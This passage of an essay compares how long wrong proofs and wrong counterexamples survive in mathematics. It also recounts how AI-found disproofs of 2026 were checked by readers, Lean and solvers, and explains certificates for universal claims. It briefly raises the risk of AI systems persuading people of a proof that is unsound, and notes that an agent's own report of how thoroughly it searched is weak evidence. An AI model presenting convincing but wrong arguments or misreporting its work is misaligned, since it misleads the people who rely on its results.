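Some errors did little damage. In 1983 Moh published a computer search for possible two-variable counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture of degree up to 100, which left only six cases to examine. A flaw in the search went unnoticed for 22 years, until Wang (2005), in *On the Jacobian Conjecture*, programmed it again and found what seemed to be further exceptions. Wang then used Moh's theory to modify the algorithm and recovered the original claim.

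### A wrong lemma and a one-line example

Yucai Su's claimed proof for two variables stood for a much shorter time. Su posted a version on 18 December 2005, Moh posted an objection two days later, and Su posted a new version by 30 December. Moh then objected to a lemma in the new version on which, in Moh's view, the whole proof depended.

In the case Moh chose, the lemma says that a certain polynomial F must have the form y³ + cx, where c is a constant. Su derived this from an equation linking F to a second polynomial, P:

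−2 × (P/F) × (derivative of F in y) + 3 × (derivative of P in y) = −x

Moh's example is F = y²(y + x) and P = y(y + x). Here P/F is 1/y, and the derivative of F is y(3y + 2x), so the left side becomes

−2(3y + 2x) + 3(2y + x) = −x

The equation holds, but F doesn't have the form the lemma requires. Moh also identified the faulty step, an inequality that did not follow from the earlier ones.

In *Some Remarks on "Proof of Two Dimensional Jacobian Conjecture"*, Su (2006) thanked Moh in May for finding errors and gaps in a lemma, and defended a newer version of the proof. By August the remarks were in their ninth version. *Generalizations of local bijectivity of Keller maps* announced a proof of the two-variable case in 2016. Yang (2026) still describes that case as open in *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over $\mathbb{C}^n$ and its Complete Resolution*.

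Moh's example did not disprove the conjecture, so Su could keep revising the argument, and readers might have to check each new version from the beginning.

### The missing wrong counterexamples

Wrong counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture are much harder to find in the literature than wrong proofs. 李 mentions past work that seemed close to a proof or a counterexample and then turned out to be faulty, but names no counterexample. No wrong counterexample seems to have both a recorded date and a published refutation, which would show how long it stood.

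The most likely reason is that mathematicians discard false candidates before announcing them. Computing the determinant takes minutes, and a candidate fails if its determinant is not constant. In two variables, some candidates can be ruled out even faster. Van den Essen cites a theorem of Arne Magnus that a map satisfying the conjecture's condition is invertible if either polynomial has prime degree. So x + x²y, which has degree 3, cannot be one of the two polynomials in a counterexample in the plane.

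If counterexamples are easy to check, we'd expect to find no record of false ones, but that absence could have other explanations. Mathematicians may have tried to prove the conjecture far more often than to refute it, and so offered few counterexamples. Amateurs may also have announced false counterexamples that no expert answered in print. 李 reports that some researchers jokingly call the problem a graveyard for amateur scientists.

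Wrong counterexamples have been published on other problems. In the 1990s, one stood for several years on the Busemann–Petty problem, a question about the volumes of convex bodies. No short calculation could confirm that the counterexample worked, so it had to rely on a proof.

### Euler's conjecture and the Hirsch conjecture

Two correct counterexamples show how far the work of checking can vary. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that for any n above 2, at least n positive nth powers are needed to add up to another nth power. For fifth powers, this means at least five. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published a paper of two sentences in which they reported the result of a computer search:

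27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Lander and Parkin refuted Euler's sum of powers conjecture, which had lasted 197 years, with the counterexample 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. The four terms on the left are 14,348,907; 4,182,119,424; 16,105,100,000; and 41,615,795,893. They add up to 61,917,364,224, which is 144⁵. A patient person can check this with pencil and paper in a quarter of an hour, without trusting the computer that found the numbers. Lander and Parkin also said that this was the smallest example. That claim covers every smaller combination, so a reader has to trust the computer or repeat the search.

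The Hirsch conjecture, from 1957, is about polytopes, the equivalents of polygons and polyhedra in any number of dimensions. A polytope's facets are its flat outer pieces, such as the six faces of a cube. Its diameter is the largest number of edges that the shortest route between two corners can have. Warren Hirsch conjectured that the diameter is never more than the number of facets minus the number of dimensions. A cube exactly meets this limit, since opposite corners are three edges apart and 6 − 3 = 3.

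In 2010, Francisco Santos announced a counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture with 43 dimensions and 86 facets. Santos didn't check it by listing its corners and measuring distances, but started from a five-dimensional polytope with 48 facets and two special corners, arranged so that every facet touches exactly one of them. The shortest route between these corners has six edges, well within the conjecture's limit of 48 − 5 = 43.

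Santos then proved that if a polytope of this kind has more than twice as many facets as dimensions, one can build another with one more dimension, one more facet and a route at least one edge longer. Each step lengthens the route but leaves the conjectured limit at 43, because facets and dimensions increase together. After 38 steps, the polytope has 43 dimensions, 86 facets and a route of at least 6 + 38 = 44 edges, one more than the limit.

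This is a theorem-dependent counterexample. A computer can confirm the six-edge distance in the small polytope, but an overseer also has to accept the theorem that turns that polytope into a counterexample in 43 dimensions. Both Santos's result and Lander and Parkin's were right, so we can learn from them how much effort checking takes, but not how long errors last. An error in Santos's theorem would have been much easier to miss than an error in Lander and Parkin's sum of four fifth powers. Santos and two colleagues later found a counterexample in 20 dimensions, which was small enough for a computer to construct explicitly.

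### Simpson's counterexample

One case seems to contradict the idea that counterexamples are easy to oversee. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem about describing shapes with algebraic structures called ∞-groupoids. An ∞-groupoid records the points of a shape, the paths between points, the deformations of one path into another, and so on without end. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that ∞-groupoids in which the rules for combining paths hold exactly could describe every shape, if we ignore stretching and bending.

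In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper arguing that this was false for an ordinary sphere. Under the exact rules, combining two-dimensional deformations side by side or one after the other has to give the same result. Simpson showed that this forces a certain connection between the two-dimensional and three-dimensional information about a shape to vanish, which it doesn't for the sphere. Simpson was right, but Voevodsky kept believing the 1991 theorem until the autumn of 2013.

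Voevodsky explained the delay in a 2014 lecture. He and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Simpson had not found the faulty step in their proof, so other mathematicians could not easily tell which of the two papers contained a mistake. Nobody pressed Kapranov and Voevodsky on it, partly because both were highly regarded. The counterexample did not settle the question, but it made researchers wary, and they stopped using the result.

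The sphere is a familiar object, but readers had to check the claim that no structure of the required kind describes it, which is a universal claim about infinitely many structures. Nobody could replace Simpson's argument for this claim with a calculation, so the community had one proof against another. In the terms used here, the counterexample was theorem-dependent, and its trusted base included a piece of homotopy theory that few people could assess with confidence.

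Moh's objection to Su, by contrast, identified the step that failed and included a two-line calculation, and Su acknowledged errors within months. The calculation probably doesn't explain the difference by itself, because Su was defending a new claim and Voevodsky an established one. But it is hard to imagine two specialists disagreeing for 15 years about whether 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ equals 144⁵.

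The case also shows that "how long did the error survive?" can have two answers:

| Wrong claim | Time until a public objection | Time until an author accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Kempe's proof (1879) | 11 years | 12 years |
| Kraus's proof (1884) | 142 years | Never (Kraus died in 1886) |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem (1991) | 7 years | 22 years |
| Su's proof (2005) | 2 days | Less than 6 months |

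An overseer who acts on the first credible objection needs only the first column. Waiting for the author to concede would have meant relying on the 1991 theorem three times as long.

### What catalogues of errors count

Individual cases don't show how common errors are, and lists of errors have helped less than one might hope. In 1935 the Belgian mathematician Maurice Lecat published a catalogue of about 500 errors by more than 300 mathematicians, including many of the most famous. Each entry gives the place of the error and who corrected it. The catalogue is good evidence that reputation doesn't guarantee correctness, but it can't show how common errors are, because Lecat could include only errors that somebody had found and didn't count the correct results the same people had published.

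Joseph Grcar's *Errors and Corrections in Mathematics Literature* (2013) compares the number of correction notices that journals publish with the number of papers. This gives a rate of corrections, not of errors. A journal with few corrections may publish careful papers, or its authors may rarely admit mistakes in print. Many notices also fix slips that don't invalidate the theorem, like the gap that Wang repaired.

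Neither count gives separate error rates for proofs and counterexamples, and without those rates, a longer list of wrong proofs is weak evidence that proofs are less reliable. If mathematicians announced 1,000 proofs and 10 counterexamples, and one in ten of each was wrong, the record would contain 100 wrong proofs and one wrong counterexample, even though the two were equally unreliable.

Survival times can be measured only for errors that someone has caught, which makes errors look shorter-lived than they are. A mistake from 1990 that will take another 50 years to find is missing from the average. The effect is probably larger for proofs, where a mistake can go unnoticed in a step that nobody rereads. Fame also biases the record. Kempe's theorem and the Jacobian conjecture attracted readers who wanted to find a mistake, whereas a lemma in an obscure paper may have been checked only by its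 referee, if by anyone. Moh, consoling Su over the failed proof, wrote that "nobody remembers the wrong ones," and Kraus's proof is in the record only because the problem later became famous and a historian went looking.

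## The AI disproofs of 2026 and how each was checked

AI systems refuted several well-known conjectures between May and December 2026. The people who checked them had similar tools and often recorded their work, so these cases are easier to compare than errors from different centuries. Some checks needed only a few sums, while others relied on more than a hundred pages of existing theory.

### A network with nine links

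Suppose a supplier sends goods from one source to several destinations through a network of one-way links. Planning is easier if the supplier can split a shipment between routes, but some shipments have to stay whole. Dinitz, Garg and Goemans proved in 1999 that the supplier can always turn a split plan into one that keeps every shipment whole, while increasing the load on any link by no more than the size of the largest shipment. Goemans conjectured that the supplier can do this without raising the total cost.

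Dmitry Rybin posted a counterexample on X on 22 July 2026, along with a ChatGPT transcript. Three shipments travel from s to t₁, t₂ and t₃. Each has a paid route and a free one, and the split plan uses both:

| Shipment | Size | Paid route | Cost per unit | Units sent | Free route | Units sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | s→t₁ | 2 | 10 | s→u→v→t₁ | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | s→t₂ | 3 | 6 | s→u→v→w→t₂ | 4 |
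| 3 | 15 | s→u→t₃ | 2 | 10 | s→u→v→w→t₃ | 5 |

The split plan costs 10 × 2 + 6 × 3 + 10 × 2 = 58. Sending any shipment whole by its paid route costs 30, so a whole-shipment plan that costs 58 or less can send at most one shipment that way.

The free routes share links, though. The split plan puts 24 units on s→u, 14 on u→v and 9 on v→w. The largest shipment is 15 units, so a whole-shipment plan may put at most 39, 29 and 24 units on these links. Each of the four cheap plans exceeds one of the limits:

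| Shipment that pays | Overloaded link | Load | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | s→u | 15 + 10 + 15 = 40 | 39 |
| 1 | v→w | 10 + 15 = 25 | 24 |
| 2 | u→v | 15 + 15 = 30 | 29 |
| 3 | s→u | 15 + 10 + 15 = 40 | 39 |

Every plan within the limits therefore has at least two paying shipments and costs at least 60, so the conjecture is false. A reader can check this in a few minutes with only addition and multiplication.

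*A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks the example in Isabelle. The archive entry is dated the day of Rybin's post. It also proves that each shipment has only the two routes in the table. A reader could easily skip that step, but an extra route might have allowed a cheaper plan.

### Grothendieck's question

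In an ordinary group with n elements, combining n copies of any element gives the identity. About 60 years ago, Alexander Grothendieck asked whether the same is true of group schemes, which are geometric versions of groups defined by polynomial equations. Kevin Buzzard writes in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that a message arrived on 11 July with a 12-page counterexample by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The counterexample was a group scheme of order 4 for which the rule fails.

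Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later, Claude Fable had produced one with 1,076 lines. Buzzard first scanned the file for malicious commands, since Lean code can delete files. He then confirmed in less than five minutes that the proof compiled, that its final statement asserted a counterexample, and that the statement used only definitions from mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

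Buzzard had once spent a week on the question, so he could judge whether the formal statement was the right one. Someone without that background could have run the same file but would have had to trust somebody else about what it proved.

### Five electric charges

An equilibrium of a set of fixed electric charges is a point where their forces cancel. James Clerk Maxwell discussed the number of such points in 1873, and mathematicians later turned his discussion into the conjecture that n charges have at most (n − 1)² equilibria, or 16 for five charges, if every equilibrium is non-degenerate. An equilibrium is non-degenerate if a slight change in the charges moves it but doesn't destroy it.

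*The Maxwell Conjecture is False* (Arathoon, Ball and Kvalheim, 2026) describes an arrangement of five charges with at least 24 equilibria, which are points where the forces balance. Three equal charges sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and two much smaller ones sit a small distance ε above and below its centre. The triangle alone has four equilibria, one of them at the centre. The small charges have a strength of ¾ε³ − (5/32)ε⁵, so their main effect near the centre cancels the triangle's. Weaker effects then determine where the forces balance, and the central equilibrium splits into 21.

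To count them, Arathoon and colleagues magnify the region around the centre. As ε shrinks, the electric potential there approaches a fixed polynomial in r, θ and z, which are the distance from the central axis, the angle around it and the height. The polynomial's equilibria are the points where its three derivatives are zero. Away from the axis and the triangle's plane, this means that sin 3θ = 0 and

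36r² + 90r cos 3θ − 144z² + 5 = 0

48z² − 72r² − 5 = 0

One solution is r = 1/3, z = √39/12 and θ = 0, which gives 4 + 30 − 39 + 5 = 0 and 13 − 8 − 5 = 0. Reflection in the plane and rotation by a third of a turn produce five more. Another six have r = 1/6 and z = ±√21/12. There are also six equilibria in the plane, two on the axis and one at the centre, for a total of 21 equilibria.

This calculation is about the polynomial, so a theorem has to connect it with real charges. The implicit function theorem, a standard result in university calculus, guarantees that all 21 points and the triangle's three other equilibria survive when ε is small enough. Another theorem shows that a slight change to the charges removes any degenerate equilibria elsewhere. The counterexample therefore depends on theorems as well as the calculation. The proof gives no specific value for ε, so readers have no set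 of five numbers to check with a calculator. Arathoon and colleagues plot the case ε = 1/6, but only as numerical evidence.

GPT-5.6 Sol suggested the idea. The three mathematicians verified the details, used two computer algebra systems for the calculations and wrote the argument in their own words. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, dates their paper to 29 July but doesn't record how long the checking took.

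Adding more pairs of small charges gives at least 4 + 20m equilibria for 3 + 2m charges. This lower bound exceeds Maxwell's limit for five and seven charges, but only equals it, at 64, for nine. The conjecture is also still open for three charges, where the limit would be 4. A follow-up paper, *From 12 to 6* (2026), lowers the proven limit for that case to 6.

### The unit-distance conjecture

The disproof of Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May, needed much more theory. Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. Its points correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős chose a distance that separates many pairs of these points and rescaled the grid to make that distance 1. With n points, the number of such pairs grows faster than n, but more slowly than n raised to any fixed power greater than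 1.

OpenAI's model replaced these numbers with the integers of larger number systems, called number fields. A number in such a field can be read as an ordinary complex number in several ways, and these readings together are the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional lattice. The model looked for numbers whose size is 1 in every reading. Two lattice points that differ by one of these numbers are one unit apart in every coordinate. Keeping one complex coordinate of each lattice point in a bounded region therefore gives a set of points in the plane with many pairs one unit apart.

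For this to beat the grid, the count of such numbers has to grow quickly while the lattice stays reasonably dense. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s gives an infinite sequence of suitable number fields.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof by nine mathematicians, in which the number of unit distances among n points grows like n to the power 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. The extra factor over n doesn't reach 2 until n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, so nobody could test the result by counting pairs. Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised the exponent to 1.014114, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026). His arrangements have many more unit distances for large n, but checking the result still requires a proof.

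OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the disproof because Litt knew the relevant number theory, and Litt writes that it didn't take long to be convinced. Victor Wang thought the process went smoothly because the whole argument fits on a few pages for a reader with one or two semesters of graduate number theory. Wang added that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer argument. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine people named on the paper, lacked the background to assess the proof in detail, so the paper doesn't represent nine independent checks. The check was quick because the proof was short and the readers were well chosen, and a proof of the conjecture with the same advantages could have been just as quick to check.

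The first Lean checks were conditional. On 26 May, Buzzard heard that the company Logical Intelligence had formalised the argument, but only to show that the counterexample follows if the older number theory is right. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes another conditional version, with 14,831 lines, and compares it with one of about 33,000 lines that assumes the same two results. Proving those results on paper takes more than 100 pages. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version that assumed nothing beyond Lean's axioms. GPT-5.6 Sol had written 1.2 million lines for it in three weeks. That is about half the size of mathlib, which took nine years to write.

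### Claude's operator

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI released counterexamples to two more famous conjectures within days of each other. Anthropic's, released on 2 December, concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. For example, a rotation of ordinary space moves most points but sends the line along its axis to itself, so that line is called an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles like ordinary space) has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. A bounded operator can stretch lengths by at most a fixed factor, and a closed subspace contains all of its limit points.

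Claude constructed an operator that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. This counterexample is an infinite object, and proving that it works means ruling out infinitely many subspaces. Even so, the paper is only five pages long, according to Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026).

Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument for the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. The argument also came with 3,753 lines of Lean. By 6 December an outside group had rebuilt the formal proof and run it through three separate checking programs. All three accepted it, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

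The audit also tested whether the Lean statement matched the original problem. Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found such operators in the 1980s on Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles, so a Lean proof about Banach spaces would have shown nothing new. The auditors traced the definitions and confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces. They also deleted the word "closed" from the statement, and the proof then failed, as it should have, because every operator on such a space has a non-closed invariant subspace.

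The result also contradicts two 2023 preprints, one by Enflo and one by Charles Neville, which claimed that every such operator on a Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace. Like Simpson's sphere, the operator shows that earlier proofs are wrong without locating the errors, but this time a machine has checked the refutation.

### What Lean accepted about exotic four-spheres

OpenAI's papers of 4 December are about four-dimensional spheres. Two spaces have the same topology if some one-to-one matching of their points is continuous in both directions. They have the same smooth structure if some such matching is also smooth in both directions, with no corners or infinitely steep places. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was that any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere also has its smooth structure. A counterexample is called an exotic four-sphere.

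Showing that a space is exotic requires ruling out every smooth correspondence with the standard sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that this takes an invariant, a quantity that must agree for any two smoothly equivalent spaces, so if it differs, no smooth correspondence exists. Alpöge's three points served the same purpose for the Jacobian map, but anyone can check them with arithmetic, while proving that a four-dimensional invariant is in fact invariant takes a large body of theory.

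Lean accepted a proof that the conjecture is false. The proof gives a specific space, shows that it has the topology of the four-sphere, and then shows that its smooth structure is different, using an invariant based on monopoles, which are solutions of certain equations from physics. Because the code proves that the space has the same topology as the ordinary four-sphere, the theorem can't depend on an unintended object allowed by a loose definition.

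The rest of the release relies on prose. It claims that there are infinitely many exotic four-spheres, and it claims an exact value for the Yamabe invariant, a geometric quantity, of one of them. It also includes a separate proof of the main result that uses Khovanov homology, a tool from knot theory. The six papers run to about 465 pages, according to *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026).

As 杨 also reports, OpenAI did not run Lean when it added the files to its public repository. A separate public build did, and GeekRadar says that it accepted the theorem with only Lean's standard axioms and no missing steps. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) had scanned 327,902 lines of code by 5 December and found no skipped proofs, but had not yet run the proof or followed every definition behind the theorem.

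Kim Morrison, who helped develop the theory behind the Khovanov proof, was not ready to accept the proof just by reading it. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026), Morrison welcomes the proof but jokes that "maybe it is nonsense", because it has no Lean version yet, and invites others to help write one.

### A short proof for comparison

In July an AI system proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous universal claim that every finite network without bridges has a collection of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. A bridge is an edge whose removal disconnects part of the network, so no cycle can pass through it. In the network formed by a cube's edges, the outlines of the six faces are such a collection, since each edge borders two faces.

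The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that 64 copies of the model running in parallel found the proof in just under an hour. The article already included praise from Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, and a complaint about missing citations, so a specialist could evidently assess the proof quickly.

The formal versions also show how much counterexamples and proofs can overlap in length:

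| Result | Kind | Lines of Lean | Earlier results assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grothendieck's question | Counterexample | 1,076 | None |
| Invariant subspace problem | Counterexample | 3,753 | None |
| Cycle double cover | Proof | 5,713 | Some |
| Unit distance, conditional | Counterexample | 14,831 | Two |
| Exotic four-sphere | Counterexample | Up to 327,902 | None |
| Unit distance, complete | Counterexample | 1.2 million | None |

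Line counts are a rough guide, because they depend on how wordy the code is and how much of the theory mathlib already contains. Still, the complete unit-distance file has about 200 times as many lines as the cycle double cover proof, even though the cycle double cover result is the universal claim.

A counterexample to the cycle double cover conjecture might not have been easy to check, because an overseer would have needed a way to rule out every collection of cycles.

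### Why so many counterexamples?

Buzzard's post appeared on 20 July, the day after the Jacobian announcement, and its title reflects the mood of that summer. Counterexamples were less dominant over the year as a whole. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, includes both a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and new upper limits on how densely spheres can be packed, which are universal claims. In October, Quanta Magazine's weekly blog *Transformation* reported a "deluge" of 377 OpenAI proofs. The year's most famous result, on the Riemann hypothesis, was also a proof.

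One explanation for the summer's run is that some counterexamples were easy to find because few people had looked for them. Bloom thinks most of the human effort on unit distances went into proving the conjecture, since Erdős always believed it. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered trying to disprove it. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the experts who checked the result could have found a counterexample in a similar amount of time, but had no particular reason to try. Arul Shankar, who read the record of the model's reasoning, found that the model spent most of its effort on constructing a counterexample.

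This doesn't explain every case. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample to the unit-distance conjecture, without success. In a discussion of Buzzard's post, someone quoted a reaction to Rybin's network from a person who had spent many weeks on that problem, looking for both a proof and a disproof.

Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. Gowers reasoned that a counterexample could come from trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof seemed to need a major new idea, but did not claim that the model had found its counterexample by luck.

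Easy checking also makes counterexamples easier to find. A user who wants a network like Rybin's can ask a model repeatedly, test each answer by arithmetic and discard the failures. More attempts don't make a wrong network more likely to pass. Asking repeatedly for a proof is riskier, because each attempt is another chance of getting an argument that is wrong but convincing. Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to persuade people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. The advantage of easy checking applies to the network and the Jacobian map, but much less to the unit-distance disproof, which had to be checked as a proof.

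Short counterexamples are easier to publicise too. Rybin's network and the Jacobian map each fit in a post on X, and thousands of strangers could test them the same day. A problem's fame probably also affects publicity. Buzzard found the answer to Grothendieck's question more interesting than the answer to Erdős's, but doubted that the media could tell the two apart.

We can't tell these explanations apart from the public record, because it mostly leaves out failures. Litt notes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. To compare success rates, we would need to know how many problems each system tried and how often it was looking for a proof or a counterexample, but companies rarely publish those numbers. OpenAI put the cost of finding its ten August results at roughly $2,000 in total, but we can't tell from that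 figure how many other problems the model failed to solve.

Failed searches for counterexamples are especially easy to lose. A failed proof may survive as a document that someone later refutes, but a candidate network that breaks no limit usually disappears with the chat. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes one of the few failures that a company has publicised, in which Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis that summer. Even that failure was accompanied by a success, since the attempt improved a longstanding result on a related problem.

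## Certificates from computer algebra and solvers

Some universal claims have short certificates, as Pratt showed for prime numbers. Computer algebra systems and solvers (programs that search for values meeting a list of conditions) can produce certificates for several other kinds of universal claim.

### Adding up to a contradiction

Suppose someone claims that no numbers x and y satisfy x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 together. This is a universal claim, since it covers every possible x and y. To certify it, write the three conditions as

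x + y ≤ 1

−x ≤ −1

−y ≤ −1

and add them up. The left sides cancel, which leaves 0 ≤ −1. Any solution would make this true, so there is no solution.

In larger systems, some inequalities have to be multiplied by positive numbers before the left sides cancel. Those multipliers are the certificate, and in this example all three are 1. Farkas's lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite list of linear inequalities has no solution. So there is always short evidence for the answer, either a solution or a list of multipliers.

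Polynomial equations have a similar kind of certificate. The equations x = 0 and xy = 1 have no common solution, because

1 = y·x − (xy − 1)

for all x and y, as expanding the right side shows. At a common solution, x and xy − 1 would both be zero, and the identity would say that 1 = 0. Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, a theorem from the 1890s, guarantees that an identity like this exists whenever a list of polynomial equations has no common solution in the complex numbers. The certificate consists of the polynomials that multiply the equations, here y and −1.

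These polynomials can be far larger than the equations. De Loera, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Hilbert's Nullstellensatz and an Algorithm for Proving Combinatorial Infeasibility*, looked for small ones to prove that certain networks cannot be coloured with three colours so that linked points always differ. One way to turn this into algebra is to represent the colours by the three complex numbers whose cube is 1. The equation x² + xy + y² = 0 then forces two linked points, with values x and y, to have different colours. De Loera and colleagues solved cases with thousands of points and tens of thousands of links. The method can't always work so well because some networks have no short certificate of this kind, as *Graph Colouring is Hard for Algorithms Based on Hilbert's Nullstellensatz* (2023) shows.

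### Squares and telescoping sums

The Nullstellensatz cannot certify that equations have no real solutions when they have complex ones, as x² + 1 = 0 does. A certificate for such equations can use the fact that the square of a real number is never negative. The identity −1 = x² − (x² + 1) shows that a real solution would make −1 the square of a real number.

A sum of squares can also certify an inequality. For example, x² − xy + y² is never negative, because it equals (x − y/2)² + ¾y². Finding such a sum may take a computer, but checking it only requires expanding the squares. Some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares of polynomials, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y², which Theodore Motzkin published in 1967. Emil Artin proved in the 1920s that every polynomial that is never negative is a sum of squares of fractions of polynomials, although the fractions may be complicated.

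A more general theorem, the Positivstellensatz, combines squares with equations and inequalities. An AI agent used certificates of this type in a result about Kochen–Specker sets, which come from the foundations of quantum mechanics. A Kochen–Specker set is a collection of directions in space that nobody can label with 0s and 1s so that any three mutually perpendicular directions include exactly one 1 and no two perpendicular directions are both 1. The smallest known set has 31 directions. Li and Ganesh (2026), in *Climbing the SkyLadder*, report that the agent raised the proven lower bound from 24 to 25.

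The agent listed the possible patterns of right angles among up to 24 directions and used a solver to look for patterns that cannot be labelled. Some of these patterns do not contradict the claim, because no real directions have those right angles. The agent produced 1,027 certificates proving this for the patterns it needed to exclude. Programs proved sound in Lean then checked these certificates and the evidence that the list of patterns was complete. For 24 directions, the checks took 46.6 hours of processor time on a laptop.

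Li and Ganesh list what a reader still has to trust: Lean and its library, a 35-line statement of the claim, the compiled checkers, and the scripts that handled the files and collected the results. The list does not include the agent's search code. Not having to trust that code matters more when the agent has concluded that no such set exists than when it has found one, because the agent's own account of how thoroughly it searched is weak evidence.

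Other certificates prove formulas for sums. Consider the claim that the binomial coefficients C(n, k), which count the ways to choose k things from n, add up to 2ⁿ for every whole number n. Divide each coefficient by 2ⁿ, so that the claim becomes that the terms F(n, k) = C(n, k)/2ⁿ add up to 1. In the method of Herbert Wilf and Doron Zeilberger, a computer looks for a second formula, G, such that

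F(n+1, k) − F(n, k) = G(n, k+1) − G(n, k)

Here G(n, k) = −C(n, k−1)/2ⁿ⁺¹ works. Both sides equal (C(n, k−1) − C(n, k))/2ⁿ⁺¹ by the rule C(n+1, k) = C(n, k) + C(n, k−1). If we sum both sides over every k, neighbouring terms on the right cancel and leave 0, so the sum of F doesn't change when n increases by 1. The sum is 1 at n = 0, so it is 1 for every n.

F and G are a Wilf–Zeilberger pair. G is F multiplied by −k/(2(n − k + 1)), so this one fraction suffices as a certificate for infinitely many sums.

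### Programs that return evidence

Some programs supply certificates as a matter of course. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, define a certifying algorithm as one that returns, with every answer, an easily checked witness that a bug has not corrupted it. They give the example of greatest common divisors. An ordinary program might report that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. A certifying one adds that

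18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the right side, and therefore divides 18. This means no common divisor is larger than 18, so the user only has to confirm the sum and check that 18 divides both numbers.

Two of the four authors, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, adopted the approach after a mistake in LEDA, their software library. In 1991 they added a program to LEDA that decides whether a network is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper without any links crossing. The method was well known and correct, but in 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the program had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it in which no links crossed. The program had a bug, which took days to find.

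The program was wrong about a universal claim, that every drawing of the network has a crossing, and the drawing without crossings was a counterexample that users could check directly. Without that drawing, they had no way to tell that the answer was wrong. The later version supports a "no" by identifying one of two small networks inside the large one: either five points that are all linked to each other, or two groups of three points, with each point linked to every point in the other group. These links may pass through extra points. A short counting argument shows that neither small network can be drawn without a crossing.

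In 1930 Kazimierz Kuratowski published a proof that every non-planar network contains one of these two. The user doesn't need to know this theorem, which only explains why the program can always find a certificate. Farkas's lemma and the Nullstellensatz likewise guarantee that certificates exist. An overseer who has the multipliers only needs to add up the inequalities, without having to trust the theorem behind them. By contrast, to accept a counterexample such as Santos's polytope in 43 dimensions, the overseer must also accept the theorem it depends on.

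McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They prove that any program can be made to return some kind of witness without becoming much slower, if someone has a formal proof that the program is correct. They call this construction artificial and say that finding a natural certificate for a new problem is still "an art form".

### Less than a kilobyte against 200 terabytes

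Satisfiability solvers show how unequal the evidence for a "yes" and a "no" can be. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) studied whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They proved that this is possible up to n = 7,824 and impossible from 7,825 on.

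Heule and colleagues gave each number a variable, true for red and false for blue. A satisfying assignment for 7,824 takes one bit per variable, less than a kilobyte in total, and a computer can check it in a second. To rule out 7,825, they split the problem into a million cases and had a solver refute each one. The search took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 cores, and the proof filled almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times the size of the assignment.

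An unsatisfiability proof is a list of new conditions, each of which follows from earlier ones, ending in a contradiction. Take the four-part formula from the discussion of NP, with its parts numbered:

1. a or b
2. not a or b
3. a or not b
4. not a or not b

The proof has two steps. First, if a were false, condition 1 would make b true and condition 3 would fail, so the proof adds "a" as condition 5. Second, with a true, condition 2 makes b true and condition 4 fails, so neither value of a works.

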